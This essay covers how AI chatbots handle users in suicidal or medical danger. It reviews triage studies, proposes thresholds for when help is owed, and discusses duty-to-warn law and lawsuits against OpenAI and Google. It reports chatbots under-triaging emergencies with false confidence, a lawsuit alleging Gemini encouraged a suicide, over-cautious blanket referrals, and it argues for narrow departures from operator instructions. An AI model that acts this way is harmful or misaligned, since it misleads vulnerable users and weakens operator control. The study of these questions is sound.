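The chatbots rarely tried to find out why a user was refusing help. They urged the user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, and asked what stood in the way in 173 of them. On Herman's later account of helping, this may be the worst of the faults that Nepal and colleagues found, because a helper who never asks can't tell whether the person fears the police, has called before and found it useless, or can't face a telephone call. The chatbots were also only slightly more persistent when the danger was more serious. Users who expressed an intention to act got an average of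 1.26 more rounds of recommendations than those who expressed a passive wish to be dead.

The simulated users had no age or history and refused in the same words each time, whereas a real person might soften or explain the refusal. The study also can't show how persistent a chatbot *should* be, because it included no real people whom persistence might help or put off.

### The same model in another company's product

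Developers add safeguards to their own apps that other businesses may not get. The subscription business, for example, would probably reach its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another company's model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in March 2026. They used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by how dangerous it would be to answer them directly. They asked each of five models every question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which produced 30,000 replies.

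Through the API, the models gave direct answers to the most dangerous questions 24.8% of the time, against 4.6% in the apps. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. Gemini was the exception, and answered slightly more often in its app. Among the direct answers to these two groups of questions, about a third contained no referral to a crisis service or a professional. An earlier round of the same test, with three older models, had found that all three declined the most dangerous questions, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

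A direct answer can be the right one. One of the 30 questions comes from a user who is having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Through the API, Grok answered it directly all 100 times, but in its consumer app every reply was a refusal, a deflection or a generic safety message. Some of those replies may have included a hotline number, but a user who got a refusal could reasonably feel turned away. A measure that counts refusals as safe would score the app above the API on this question.

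Cantor and colleagues sent questions to the API without operator instructions, and they expect products with their own instructions to fall between the two sets of results. That seems reasonable for an app whose maker has thought about suicide, but less clearly so for a billing assistant whose instructions mention only payments and refunds.

### Physical emergencies

OpenAI has said that about 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health (cited in Cantor and colleagues), and some of these must come from people who need an ambulance. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three assistants through their ordinary websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Fifty of the questions described someone who needed emergency care at once. Respiratory physicians judged the replies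 without knowing which assistant had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in four of the fifty emergencies (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 in eleven (22%).

The researchers also asked every question a second time in a new conversation. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent replies to 94% of the questions, Gemini to 89.3% and Grok to 84.7%. Users normally ask once, so for some questions the advice they get may depend on chance.

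An earlier study reported much worse results and attracted more attention. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and what relatives said, which gave 960 replies. Each time, ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going immediately to an emergency department. Of the 64 replies to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within one or two days.

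That figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma case, the model mentioned a warning sign and then gave a reason to discount it. When the researchers tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the model made no such error in 128 replies. The study is therefore better evidence that the service can misjudge a worsening illness than that it misses half of all emergencies.

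According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI objected that it designed ChatGPT Health for longer conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) similarly objects that the test forced the model to pick a letter and forbade it to ask for clarification, which a sensible adviser might do first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the test did, so the service is unlikely to do better with them.

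Both sides have a point. Xiao and colleagues let the assistants answer freely and found fewer errors, but still too many for people to rely on the assistants in an emergency. Because the two studies used different models and questions, comparing them can't show how much the answer format mattered. Neither study tested the assistants with frightened users. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when the system was right.

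The same study found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in its warnings about suicide. It can display a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when he described only his symptoms, and in none of 16 when he added that his blood tests were normal. Only four of a wider set of 14 descriptions ever triggered it. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one, the opposite of what a clinician would want.

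An assistant's stated confidence does not help to identify these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to state their confidence in each judgement. They expressed high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 that underestimated a psychiatric emergency.

### Unneeded alarms

The opposite error is sending people for help they don't need. Tests such as those by Nepal and colleagues and by Rein and colleagues can't measure this, because every simulated user is in distress.

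Ramaswamy and colleagues did include patients who could safely have stayed at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than they needed in 83 of 128 replies (65%). Most of these replies suggested an ordinary appointment with a doctor, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. The rate was 34% when the description included test results and 95% when it included only symptoms and history. Most people who consult an assistant at home have no test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would experience, at least when the assistant has to answer by choosing a letter.

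According to the review of suicide risk assessment, one study of veterans found that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini, as a group, underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of severity. These models are old now, but the result shows why counting missed emergencies is not enough. A model that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but its advice would be useless for telling which cases were urgent.

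A needless hotline number burdens the user less than a needless trip to hospital, but it can still do harm. In the opinion article *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, the computer scientist and law professor Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argue that blunt referrals can cause shame and deepen hopelessness. They add that some people turn to a chatbot because they already know about hotlines and want something else. Miers and Yeh are arguing against making companies liable, and they don't measure how often this happens. However, Nepal and colleagues also mention recent work arguing that safety training makes chatbots less clinically helpful by inserting crisis resources where they don't belong.

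### Do referrals and chatbots help?

Nepal and colleagues summarise discouraging earlier research on referrals in other settings. When a search engine shows crisis line information to people searching about suicide, only a minority call. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis do not attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, made people more likely to do so. People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

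A chatbot's referral could still save lives if even a small minority of callers gets help in time, and it takes only a second to read. But no study discussed here followed real users to see whether they called the number an assistant gave them, or whether one wording worked better than another. Platformer notes that users can easily ignore such messages. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it easier to message an emergency contact or call a hotline. That seems more promising than repeating the number, because it removes a step for someone who may struggle to act.

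There is also some evidence that the conversation itself can help. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. In the Mental Health UK survey, two thirds of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. In the same group, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

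We can't subtract one of these percentages from another to find out whether chatbots do more good than harm. The surveys rely on people's own accounts of what a chatbot did for them, and have no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Someone who believes that Replika kept her alive may be right, or she might have turned to a friend without it. The surveys also leave out anyone who died after talking to a chatbot.

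## How sure must an assistant be, and can instructions stop it from helping?

The billing customer's message about an overdose might be true, exaggerated or a bad joke, and most signs of danger in a chat are much weaker than this. An assistant's duty therefore depends partly on how likely the danger is. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives an extreme example in *Duty and Doubt*. You could make a phone call to save someone who would otherwise die in the next five minutes, but you have no duty to call because you can't know whom to ring.

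### A threshold for each kind of help

Let p be the chance that a user is in real danger. Helping brings a benefit B to a user who is in danger and imposes a cost C on one who isn't. The expected benefit of helping is p × B, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C.

If we simply compared these two amounts, we would treat causing harm and failing to prevent it as equally bad. Lazar notes that deontologists, who think duties and rights limit how we may pursue good results, usually consider causing harm worse. We can allow for this by giving the cost an extra weight, k. The assistant must then help when

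p × B ≥ k × (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + kC) ≥ kC. The threshold, p*, is therefore

p* = kC / (B + kC)

The formula leaves out what the helper loses by helping. That would be a serious omission in the driver's case, but it matters little when helping means writing another reply.

The numbers in this section are illustrative. Let B be 10,000 and k be 10. A safety message, meaning a sentence or two urging the user to call the emergency services, does 1 unit of harm to someone who doesn't need it. The threshold is 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%, so the assistant must give the message if there is a one in a thousand chance that the user is in danger. Sending someone to the user's door does far more harm when nothing is wrong. It may frighten the user and embarrass them in front of their neighbours, and it keeps an ambulance crew from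 helping somebody else. If that harm is 500 units, the threshold is 5,000 / 15,000, or about 33%.

People will disagree about k, so the table shows how much depends on it. It also includes an intermediate step, in which a member of the operator's staff takes over the chat, at an assumed cost of 20.

| Act of help | Cost to a user who is safe | Threshold if k = 1 | Threshold if k = 10 | Threshold if k = 50 |
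|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety message | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Staff member takes over | 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Someone goes to the door | 500 | 5% | 33% | 71% |

The message has a threshold of 0.5% or less in every column, so people who disagree widely about k can still agree that the assistant must give it to the billing customer, though they would find it harder to agree about the visit.

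Using the same B for every act is a simplification. A message helps only if the user acts on it, and research on other kinds of referral suggests that most people don't. If a message saved only one in twenty of the people a visit would save, its B would fall to 500 and its threshold would rise to about 2%. For the same reason, an assistant need not keep repeating a hotline number to a user who refuses it. The user may be in as much danger after ten refusals as before, but an eleventh mention will probably do little good.

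### One flag, two answers

Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations, and 500 of the users are in real danger. (OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in about the same proportion of messages, though such signs don't always mean the user is in danger.) The company running the assistant uses a detector to flag conversations in which the user seems to be in danger. It catches 90% of the users in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

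The detector flags 450 people who are in danger and 9,995 who are not (1% of the 999,500 safe users). Only about 4% of its 10,445 flags are right. There are about 2,000 safe users for each one in danger, so even a 1% error rate among safe users produces far more false alarms than true ones. This surprises most people, because a detector that is right about 99% of safe users sounds very reliable.

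A flagged user therefore has about a 4% chance of being in danger, which is forty times the threshold for a safety message but far below the 33% threshold for a visit. The message would still be compulsory if it saved only one in twenty of the people it reached. An act below its threshold isn't always wrong, and an operator may print a crisis number at the foot of every reply. But a visit imposes on someone who may be perfectly well. Sending someone to the home of every flagged user would be wrong, because it would disturb 9,995 people to reach 450, and with these figures it would do slightly more harm than good even if k were 1.

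To justify visits based on a flag alone, the company would have to cut its false alarms from 9,995 to 900, or about one in every 1,100 safe users. Asking would be easier. Suppose the assistant asks each flagged user directly whether they are in danger, and 80% of those in danger say yes, as do 2% of the others. That would give 360 yeses from users in danger and about 200 from users who aren't, so someone who says yes has a 64% chance of being in danger. This is well above the threshold, although whether to send anybody also depends on privacy and consent. The 90 people who hid their danger would still have the message. Clinicians found that chatbots often don't ask this question, so they miss the easiest way to find out who needs more than a phone number.

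The detector misses 50 people in danger among almost 990,000 unflagged conversations, so the chance that any one of those users is in danger is about 0.005%. That is below every threshold in the table, so the assistant may process an ordinary refund without mentioning emergency services.

Some existing instructions for language models vary the reply with the danger. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, includes different reply instructions for different levels of risk. At the standard level, the model offers practical help and does not bring up suicide or crisis services unless the user's post calls for it. At the elevated level, it asks directly about the user's safety, mentions the 988 line and says when to call 911. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, sets a lower threshold for suggesting help. It counts it as a failure if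 the model doesn't suggest help when a user makes an ambiguous remark, such as saying they don't see how things can get better. On these figures, that policy is right if at least one in a thousand people who make such remarks is in danger, which seems likely.

But a message can also burden someone who *is* in danger. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated student with suicidal thoughts says, "I don't want a hotline slogan," but doesn't want to be alone either. Two of the three models discussed avoided the slogan but gave so much advice that they scored 5 for restraint. The third, which asked about access to means of suicide and encouraged the small steps the student was already taking, scored 8. B should therefore be the benefit of the message minus any harm it does to the person it is meant to help. A brief message that leaves room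 for conversation will usually achieve more than a long one.

### Objections to weighing at all

A Kantian may object to putting a person's life into this formula at all. If a person's dignity has no equivalent, it is wrong to value saving someone at 10,000 needless messages. In the example of the visits, the formula lets the fright of 22 people outweigh the rescue of one. Lazar describes a similar view, common among deontologists, that no number of headaches could justify letting someone die. He shows how hard it is to apply this view when the danger is uncertain. If the person might survive, the headaches seem to count in the cases where he does, and enough of them could then outweigh a real chance of his death.

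A strict ban on weighing anything against a risk to life would require the company to send an ambulance to every user, since everyone has some tiny chance of being in danger. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* tries to avoid such absurd results by proposing a category of "morally insignificant risk", which a person may disregard without failing to respect anyone's dignity. That fits the unflagged refund well. Lazar, however, warns that ignoring small probabilities encourages us to divide a risk until each part is small enough to ignore. Suppose a user has a 0.04% chance of being suicidal, the same chance of having a heart attack, and the same chance of being in danger from a violent partner. Each risk is below the threshold of 0.1%, but together they come to about 0.12%. Since one message about the emergency services would help in all three cases, p should be the chance that the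 user is in *any* danger that the message addresses.

The objection to the visits is weaker than it looks, because a visit is much worse than a headache. Sending strangers to the home of someone who is safe overrides her own account of how she is and may involve breaking down her door. Respect for persons therefore counts both for and against a visit, and k roughly represents this.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, makes a deeper objection. Multiplying a value by its probability makes sense if we aim to bring about as much of that value as possible, but Kant's rules apply to what we do. Tenenbaum argues that risk changes which act a person is performing. He says he drives badly and shoots even worse, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than a man he fired at from ten metres, yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone. Similarly, a clerk who ignores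 a plausible report of an overdose does something seriously wrong, and she doesn't need an estimate of p to know it.

Tenenbaum also thinks that someone who doesn't know whether a rule applies often has to find out. If you owe vegetarian guests a vegetarian meal, you can't just infer that a guest probably eats meat because she has always lived in Texas. You have to ask her. This is a reason for an assistant that suspects danger to ask the user, and it doesn't depend on the arithmetic above.

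Tenenbaum's account describes a person's decision better than the formula does, and for the billing customer it leads to the same conclusion. But an assistant's designers have to decide at what score the detector raises a flag and what happens next, and in doing so they implicitly choose a k. A company that required a 33% chance of danger before giving a safety message would be treating the bother to a safe user as if it deserved 5,000 times its ordinary weight. It is better for designers to know what k they are choosing than to pick a number that feels cautious. Tenenbaum accepts that differences in probability may help determine which kind of act someone performs, though he denies that a very small difference can turn a wrong act into a permissible one. So the thresholds mark the middle of a grey area, and it would be a mistake to treat a visit at 34% as compulsory and one at 32% as forbidden.

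A ranking of duties would avoid multiplication. Dargasz's delivery robot uses one, which works while the robot knows that somebody is in the water. But a customer's message about an overdose doesn't establish that one has happened, so the designers would still need a rule for how likely the danger must be before the obligation applies. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as one of the difficulties of her approach.

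Lazar thinks deontologists can use probabilities as long as they leave the agent some freedom. On one rule he suggests, a person may choose a less good act if every better one would require too great a sacrifice from her. He warns that unless deontologists work out a theory of decisions under risk, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists". His own rule would not completely prevent this. An assistant that loses nothing by helping could never use the rule's permission to do less, so it would always have to choose the act with the strongest moral reasons behind it, given the probabilities. Its choices would then depend on how much weight its designers gave to the burdens on users and to the wrong of interfering with them.

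### "Discuss billing only"

The subscription business had good reasons for limiting its assistant to payments and refunds. Companies don't want a billing service to give legal advice or discuss football, and they pay for every reply. But the business almost certainly wasn't thinking about overdoses. A clerk given the same instruction wouldn't think it applied to a customer who collapsed at her counter. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues draw on research into "intelligent disobedience", in which a machine follows the purpose of an instruction when following it literally would do harm. On that view, the assistant that tells the customer to call an ambulance is probably doing what the business would want.

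Suppose instead that the business had written: "If customers mention self-harm or a medical problem, ignore it and return to billing." This instruction is clear, but it can't cancel the duty to help. That duty belongs to the business and the developer, and neither can release itself by giving orders to a machine, just as a pool owner can't end her duty to swimmers by telling the lifeguard to stay in his chair.

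A business can't justify telling its assistant to ignore users in danger by pointing out that each customer gets the advertised service and is very unlikely to be in danger. In an example from Tenenbaum, driving your car for an hour would release a fast-moving virus that will almost certainly kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far smaller than risks we happily impose on a passenger in order to buy running shoes, but you plainly may not drive to the shop. Likewise, if one user in 2,000 is in danger, a business with 10,000 conversations a month can expect five such users every month. If it instructs the assistant to ignore them, it is deciding to leave real people without help, even though it can't name them.

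Kantians traditionally rank perfect duties above imperfect ones, so a developer that has promised the business a model that follows its instructions seems required to keep its promise and let the customer die. The developer can avoid this conflict by stating in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, that its models give emergency information whatever an operator says, so that it never makes the promise. A developer that has made the promise should still break it, because the business loses almost nothing it is entitled to want.

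The business keeps control over everything beyond the message, but the assistant has to say enough to be useful. The instructions in *Risk and Refusal* forbid a model, at every level of risk, to claim that it has contacted anyone or will do so. Nepal and colleagues included being unable to call the emergency services among the limits that chatbots admit to, and recorded whether the chatbot gave this as a reason to seek help from someone else. The billing assistant should tell the customer that it can't call the emergency services and give that as a reason to seek help from someone else. A customer who has told a company about an overdose might otherwise wait for an ambulance that nobody has called.

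*Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle mental health crises, adds that the reply should suit the user's location and language. The billing assistant has only an old address, so it should tell the customer to ring the emergency number where they are now, and it can name the number if the customer says where that is. The researchers also think that paywalls and usage limits should never cut off someone in a crisis, and they compare this with the right to dial 999 in Britain. An operator can reasonably lift its limits until the danger has passed and then reapply them, since an emergency such as an overdose doesn't last for weeks and a few more replies cost very little.

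### The case for predictable obedience

An assistant that ignores instructions whenever it thinks it has a good reason would also be dangerous. It can't see the reasons for most of an operator's rules, and because the same model serves thousands of businesses, it could repeat one bad judgement across all of them. Operators couldn't plan around it and users couldn't rely on it. Anyone who wants assistants to be safe therefore has strong reason to want them to follow instructions nearly all the time.

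Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found a cost of abandoning an assigned task even when the distraction was another person's life. They ran five versions of their simulated rescue vehicle through 1,000 missions. Each mission had five people in danger, one of whom the user had told the vehicle to save, and several hazard zones that it was not supposed to enter. In one form of the test, entering these zones broke the rule but cost no extra time:

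- The obedient version, which the researchers call "amoral", saved its assigned person every time, but it drove straight through hazard zones and ignored everyone else.
- A version that avoided the zones and turned aside whenever a rescue improved its score saved its assigned person in 50.7% of missions, and saved 1.361 people per mission on average.
- The "dutiful" version, which also avoided the zones but turned aside only if it could still complete its assignment, saved its assigned person in 81.1% of missions and 1.540 people on average.

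Keeping the commitment thus saved more people in total, not only more of the assigned ones. The dutiful version also made at most one extra rescue per mission and left its assignment only briefly. It added the detour to its task list, then rebuilt the rest of the list to return to the original job.

This is some evidence for narrow departures from instructions, but it doesn't transfer easily to a chat. The vehicles had accurate information about who was in danger and how long each person had left, so there were no false alarms. Their assigned task was also a rescue, unlike processing a refund.

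*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, applies a similar idea to office work. In some of its tasks, the agent discovers partway through that continuing would do harm, such as when a file carries a "DO NOT DELETE" tag. The agent is expected to report the problem and stop the dangerous part of the task, though it may still finish the safe parts. It fails if it carries on or buries the warning. The billing assistant should likewise put the overdose advice at the top of its reply, and it can issue the refund afterwards.

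Letting an assistant depart from a task need not make it much less useful. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated high-stakes tasks. In one, the model is asked to give a person called Alice Smith delivery access, with too little information to be sure which Alice Smith is meant. Telling the models in their instructions that they could quit made them substantially safer and had little effect on how well they did their tasks. Quitting works in these cases because it prevents a dangerous action. It would be the worst response to the overdose, where the danger is that the assistant says nothing. An operator that tells its assistant to end any conversation that becomes difficult therefore also needs to tell it what to say first.

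Another reason for caution is that people lie. If users learn that a life at risk overrides an operator's rules, some will falsely claim that someone is in danger. A man might write that his mother will die unless the assistant refunds $5,000 tonight, or that his former partner is suicidal and he needs her address. The threshold formula accounts for this because C is the harm the help would do if the claim were false. A safety message would do no harm, but the refund would cost the business $5,000, and the address could get a woman killed. An assistant can therefore find such a claim credible enough to give the emergency number and still refuse the money and the address.

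The best arrangement is probably for the developer to write and publish a fixed exception in advance. The assistant would give emergency information whatever the operator says, following a rule that everyone can know about instead of deciding for itself when to disobey. This keeps most of what is valuable about obedience, and it doesn't let the assistant override other instructions merely because it expects a better result.

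Operators can still affect what the assistant must do by telling it something it couldn't otherwise know. Suppose a charity uses the same model to train its helpline volunteers. The model plays a supervisor, and volunteers paste in scripted messages from imaginary callers. The charity tells the model that all the callers are fictional, so it no longer has to treat every message about an overdose as a possible emergency. The chance that a pasted message describes real danger may well fall below 0.1%, and a safety message after each one would only get in the way. The charity's instruction changes p but doesn't cancel the duty, so if a volunteer stops the exercise and writes that she has taken pills herself, the model has to respond to her.

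## When must someone outside the conversation be told?

The customer can ignore the billing assistant's advice to call an ambulance, but she loses control of what happens if someone calls the police about her. Officers may come to her door, and doctors may detain her. Even if she is in danger, alerting others reveals something she may have told nobody else, possibly to the wrong person, such as a violent partner who answers the door. That is why, on the earlier illustrative figures, a visit was justified only if the chance of danger was at least 33%, while a safety message needed only 0.1%.

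It also matters who is in danger. Someone who may harm herself has her own life and her own privacy at stake, so if she can think clearly, she can say whom she would want to know. A man who plans to attack other people can't decide for them that his privacy matters more than their safety. They aren't in the conversation and can't protect themselves from a plan they have never heard of. There may also be many of them, and if a true alarm would save eight people instead of one, the threshold for a visit falls from 33% to about 6% on the same figures.

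### What a therapist owes to a stranger

The best-known legal case on danger to other people is *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help get Poddar into a mental hospital. Officers detained him, but he seemed rational and they let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then told staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

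Those are the facts as her parents alleged them. The court had to decide only whether they could sue if the allegations were true, and it held that they could. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should have done so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

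The common law doesn't normally require anyone to control another person's conduct or to warn people about it. The court relied on an exception for those who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim, and decided that treating a patient creates one. The campus police also knew about Poddar, but they had no such relationship with him or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her. A court applying *Tarasoff* to an AI company would therefore have to decide whether the company's relationship with its user is more like the therapist's relationship with Poddar or the campus police's. The comparison to the therapist is stronger for a company whose AI companion encourages users to confide in it than for one that sells a billing tool.

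The therapists objected that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction is difficult but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It distinguished a warning from detention. In an earlier case it had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, because he would lose his liberty. Like the threshold formula, this distinction requires more certainty before a more intrusive act. The court added that a therapist who has to break a confidence should do so discreetly and reveal only what the danger requires.

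Justice Clark, dissenting, thought therapists would protect themselves from lawsuits by committing more patients to hospital. He quoted an estimate that psychiatrists were already confining as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. Similarly, if an AI company can be sued for missing a threat but not for making a needless report, its lawyers will advise it to report too much.

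In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2026) finds the case for extending the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies appealing. Most American states now recognise some version of the duty. Users talk to assistants about violent thoughts, and most companies already run systems that detect worrying conversations. The duty might even be less controversial for companies than for therapists, who are bound by much stricter confidentiality rules.

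Lior also sees three difficulties. Neither an AI system nor a moderator is a clinician, and even clinicians predict violence badly, so many reports would be mistaken. Companies have hundreds of millions of users, and a company that must act on what it knows may prefer to know less by monitoring less. Many users who write about violence name no target, so it is unclear whom to warn. She therefore proposes a narrow duty that would arise only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats.

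This is close to the rule that Justice Mosk wanted in 1976. He agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, and he objected to holding anyone liable for failing to predict violence. His rule is fairer to people who have to guess, but under Lior's version a company can avoid the duty by not reviewing its flags.

How much this matters depends on whether companies would stop looking. American law already requires them to report child sexual abuse material they find but not to search for it. OpenAI still made 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. So a duty to report only what a company knows about doesn't always lead companies to avoid finding out. But an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation is only a reason to fear one,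 and companies may be much less willing to look for cases they could misjudge. A legislature could close the loophole by separately requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and review threats, as New York already requires companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users.

### Three cases in which a company had warning signs

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports 25 people injured, and The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* reports 27.

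After the attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for discussing violence against other people. It had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, and banned it. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*).

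OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about how it reached that decision. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that an internal safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled it. They also allege that the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in it.

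Seven cases that families filed in April were still in progress in September. Thirty more plaintiffs then brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. On 21 September the province announced that it had filed its own suit in California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the attorney general said OpenAI would not give the province the shooter's conversations. The company did give them to the police after the shooting.

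The province's lawyers object to the threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint alleges that reviewers had found a credible risk, but OpenAI's leaders required a threat to be "credible and imminent". The attack came eight months later, so even someone who had foreseen it in June 2025 could hardly have called it imminent. *Tarasoff* does not require imminence, and Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff more than two months after telling his therapist he intended to.

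Imminence matters because, while there is time, a helper can ask questions, encourage the person to see a doctor and watch for changes, all of which intrude less than a police visit. But OpenAI gave up its best chance to do any of these when it banned the account. A ban keeps a dangerous person from using the product but doesn't protect the people she may attack. So a company that bans someone for planning violence should decide at the same time whether to tell anybody, because it may not get another chance.

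OpenAI also cited the user's privacy. The province's lawyers answer that the company's privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. That shows OpenAI was free to call the police, but not that a call would have prevented the shooting. In the Tarasoff case, the police had held the killer in custody before he killed her, and that did not prevent her death.

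Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had convinced his son that it was sentient and in love with him, and had encouraged his death. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the complaint also alleges that he drove for more than 90 minutes to a site near Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear, to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses, but no truck came. Lior also reports an allegation that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. Google offered its condolences and said Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

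In the third case, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 over a former boyfriend who had stalked her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* reproduces much of her complaint. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, treating the deactivation as a mistake. One of his conversations was titled "Violence list expansion" and others named people he was stalking. In November she reported him to OpenAI herself. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was about to be released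 when she sued.

If the allegations are true, Lior's narrow duty would cover Tumbler Ridge and Doe, because in both cases an employee looked at the flagged account. It would cover Gavalas only if someone at Google reviewed at least one of the 38 flags. The Doe case resembles *Tarasoff* most, since the company's records included the names of people it could have warned. By November, however, Doe already knew she was in danger, and she needed OpenAI to cut off the user and help the police. At Tumbler Ridge, nothing reported about the conversations suggests the user named particular victims, so the police would have been the only people worth telling.

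### Whom OpenAI tells now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, explains that automated systems flag accounts and trained staff then read the conversations in context, escalating the most serious cases for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes a new feature that lets adult users choose someone the company may tell if the user seems to be in serious danger of harming themselves.

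| Situation | Whom OpenAI may tell | Does the user have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult at risk of self-harm, no trusted contact | Nobody, under the published procedure; ChatGPT suggests crisis services | Yes, the user decides whether to seek help |
| Adult at risk of self-harm, with a trusted contact | The contact, without any details of the chat | Yes, the user chose the contact and can remove them |
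| Teenager in acute distress, account linked to a parent | The parent, without access to the chat | Little, once the accounts are linked |
| Teenager whose account OpenAI pauses for repeatedly discussing violence | The parent (announced in October 2026) | No |
| Any user who poses an imminent and credible risk to others | The police | No |

In the table, an adult who may harm himself controls who finds out, but one who threatens others does not. That seems right, although it leaves a gap for suicidal adults who never named a contact, and those with nobody to name may be the most isolated.

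OpenAI says it has also loosened its criteria for police referrals, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. That answers part of the criticism over Tumbler Ridge. But the risk must still be imminent, so it isn't clear that the new criteria would change the decision about a user who was eight months away from an attack.

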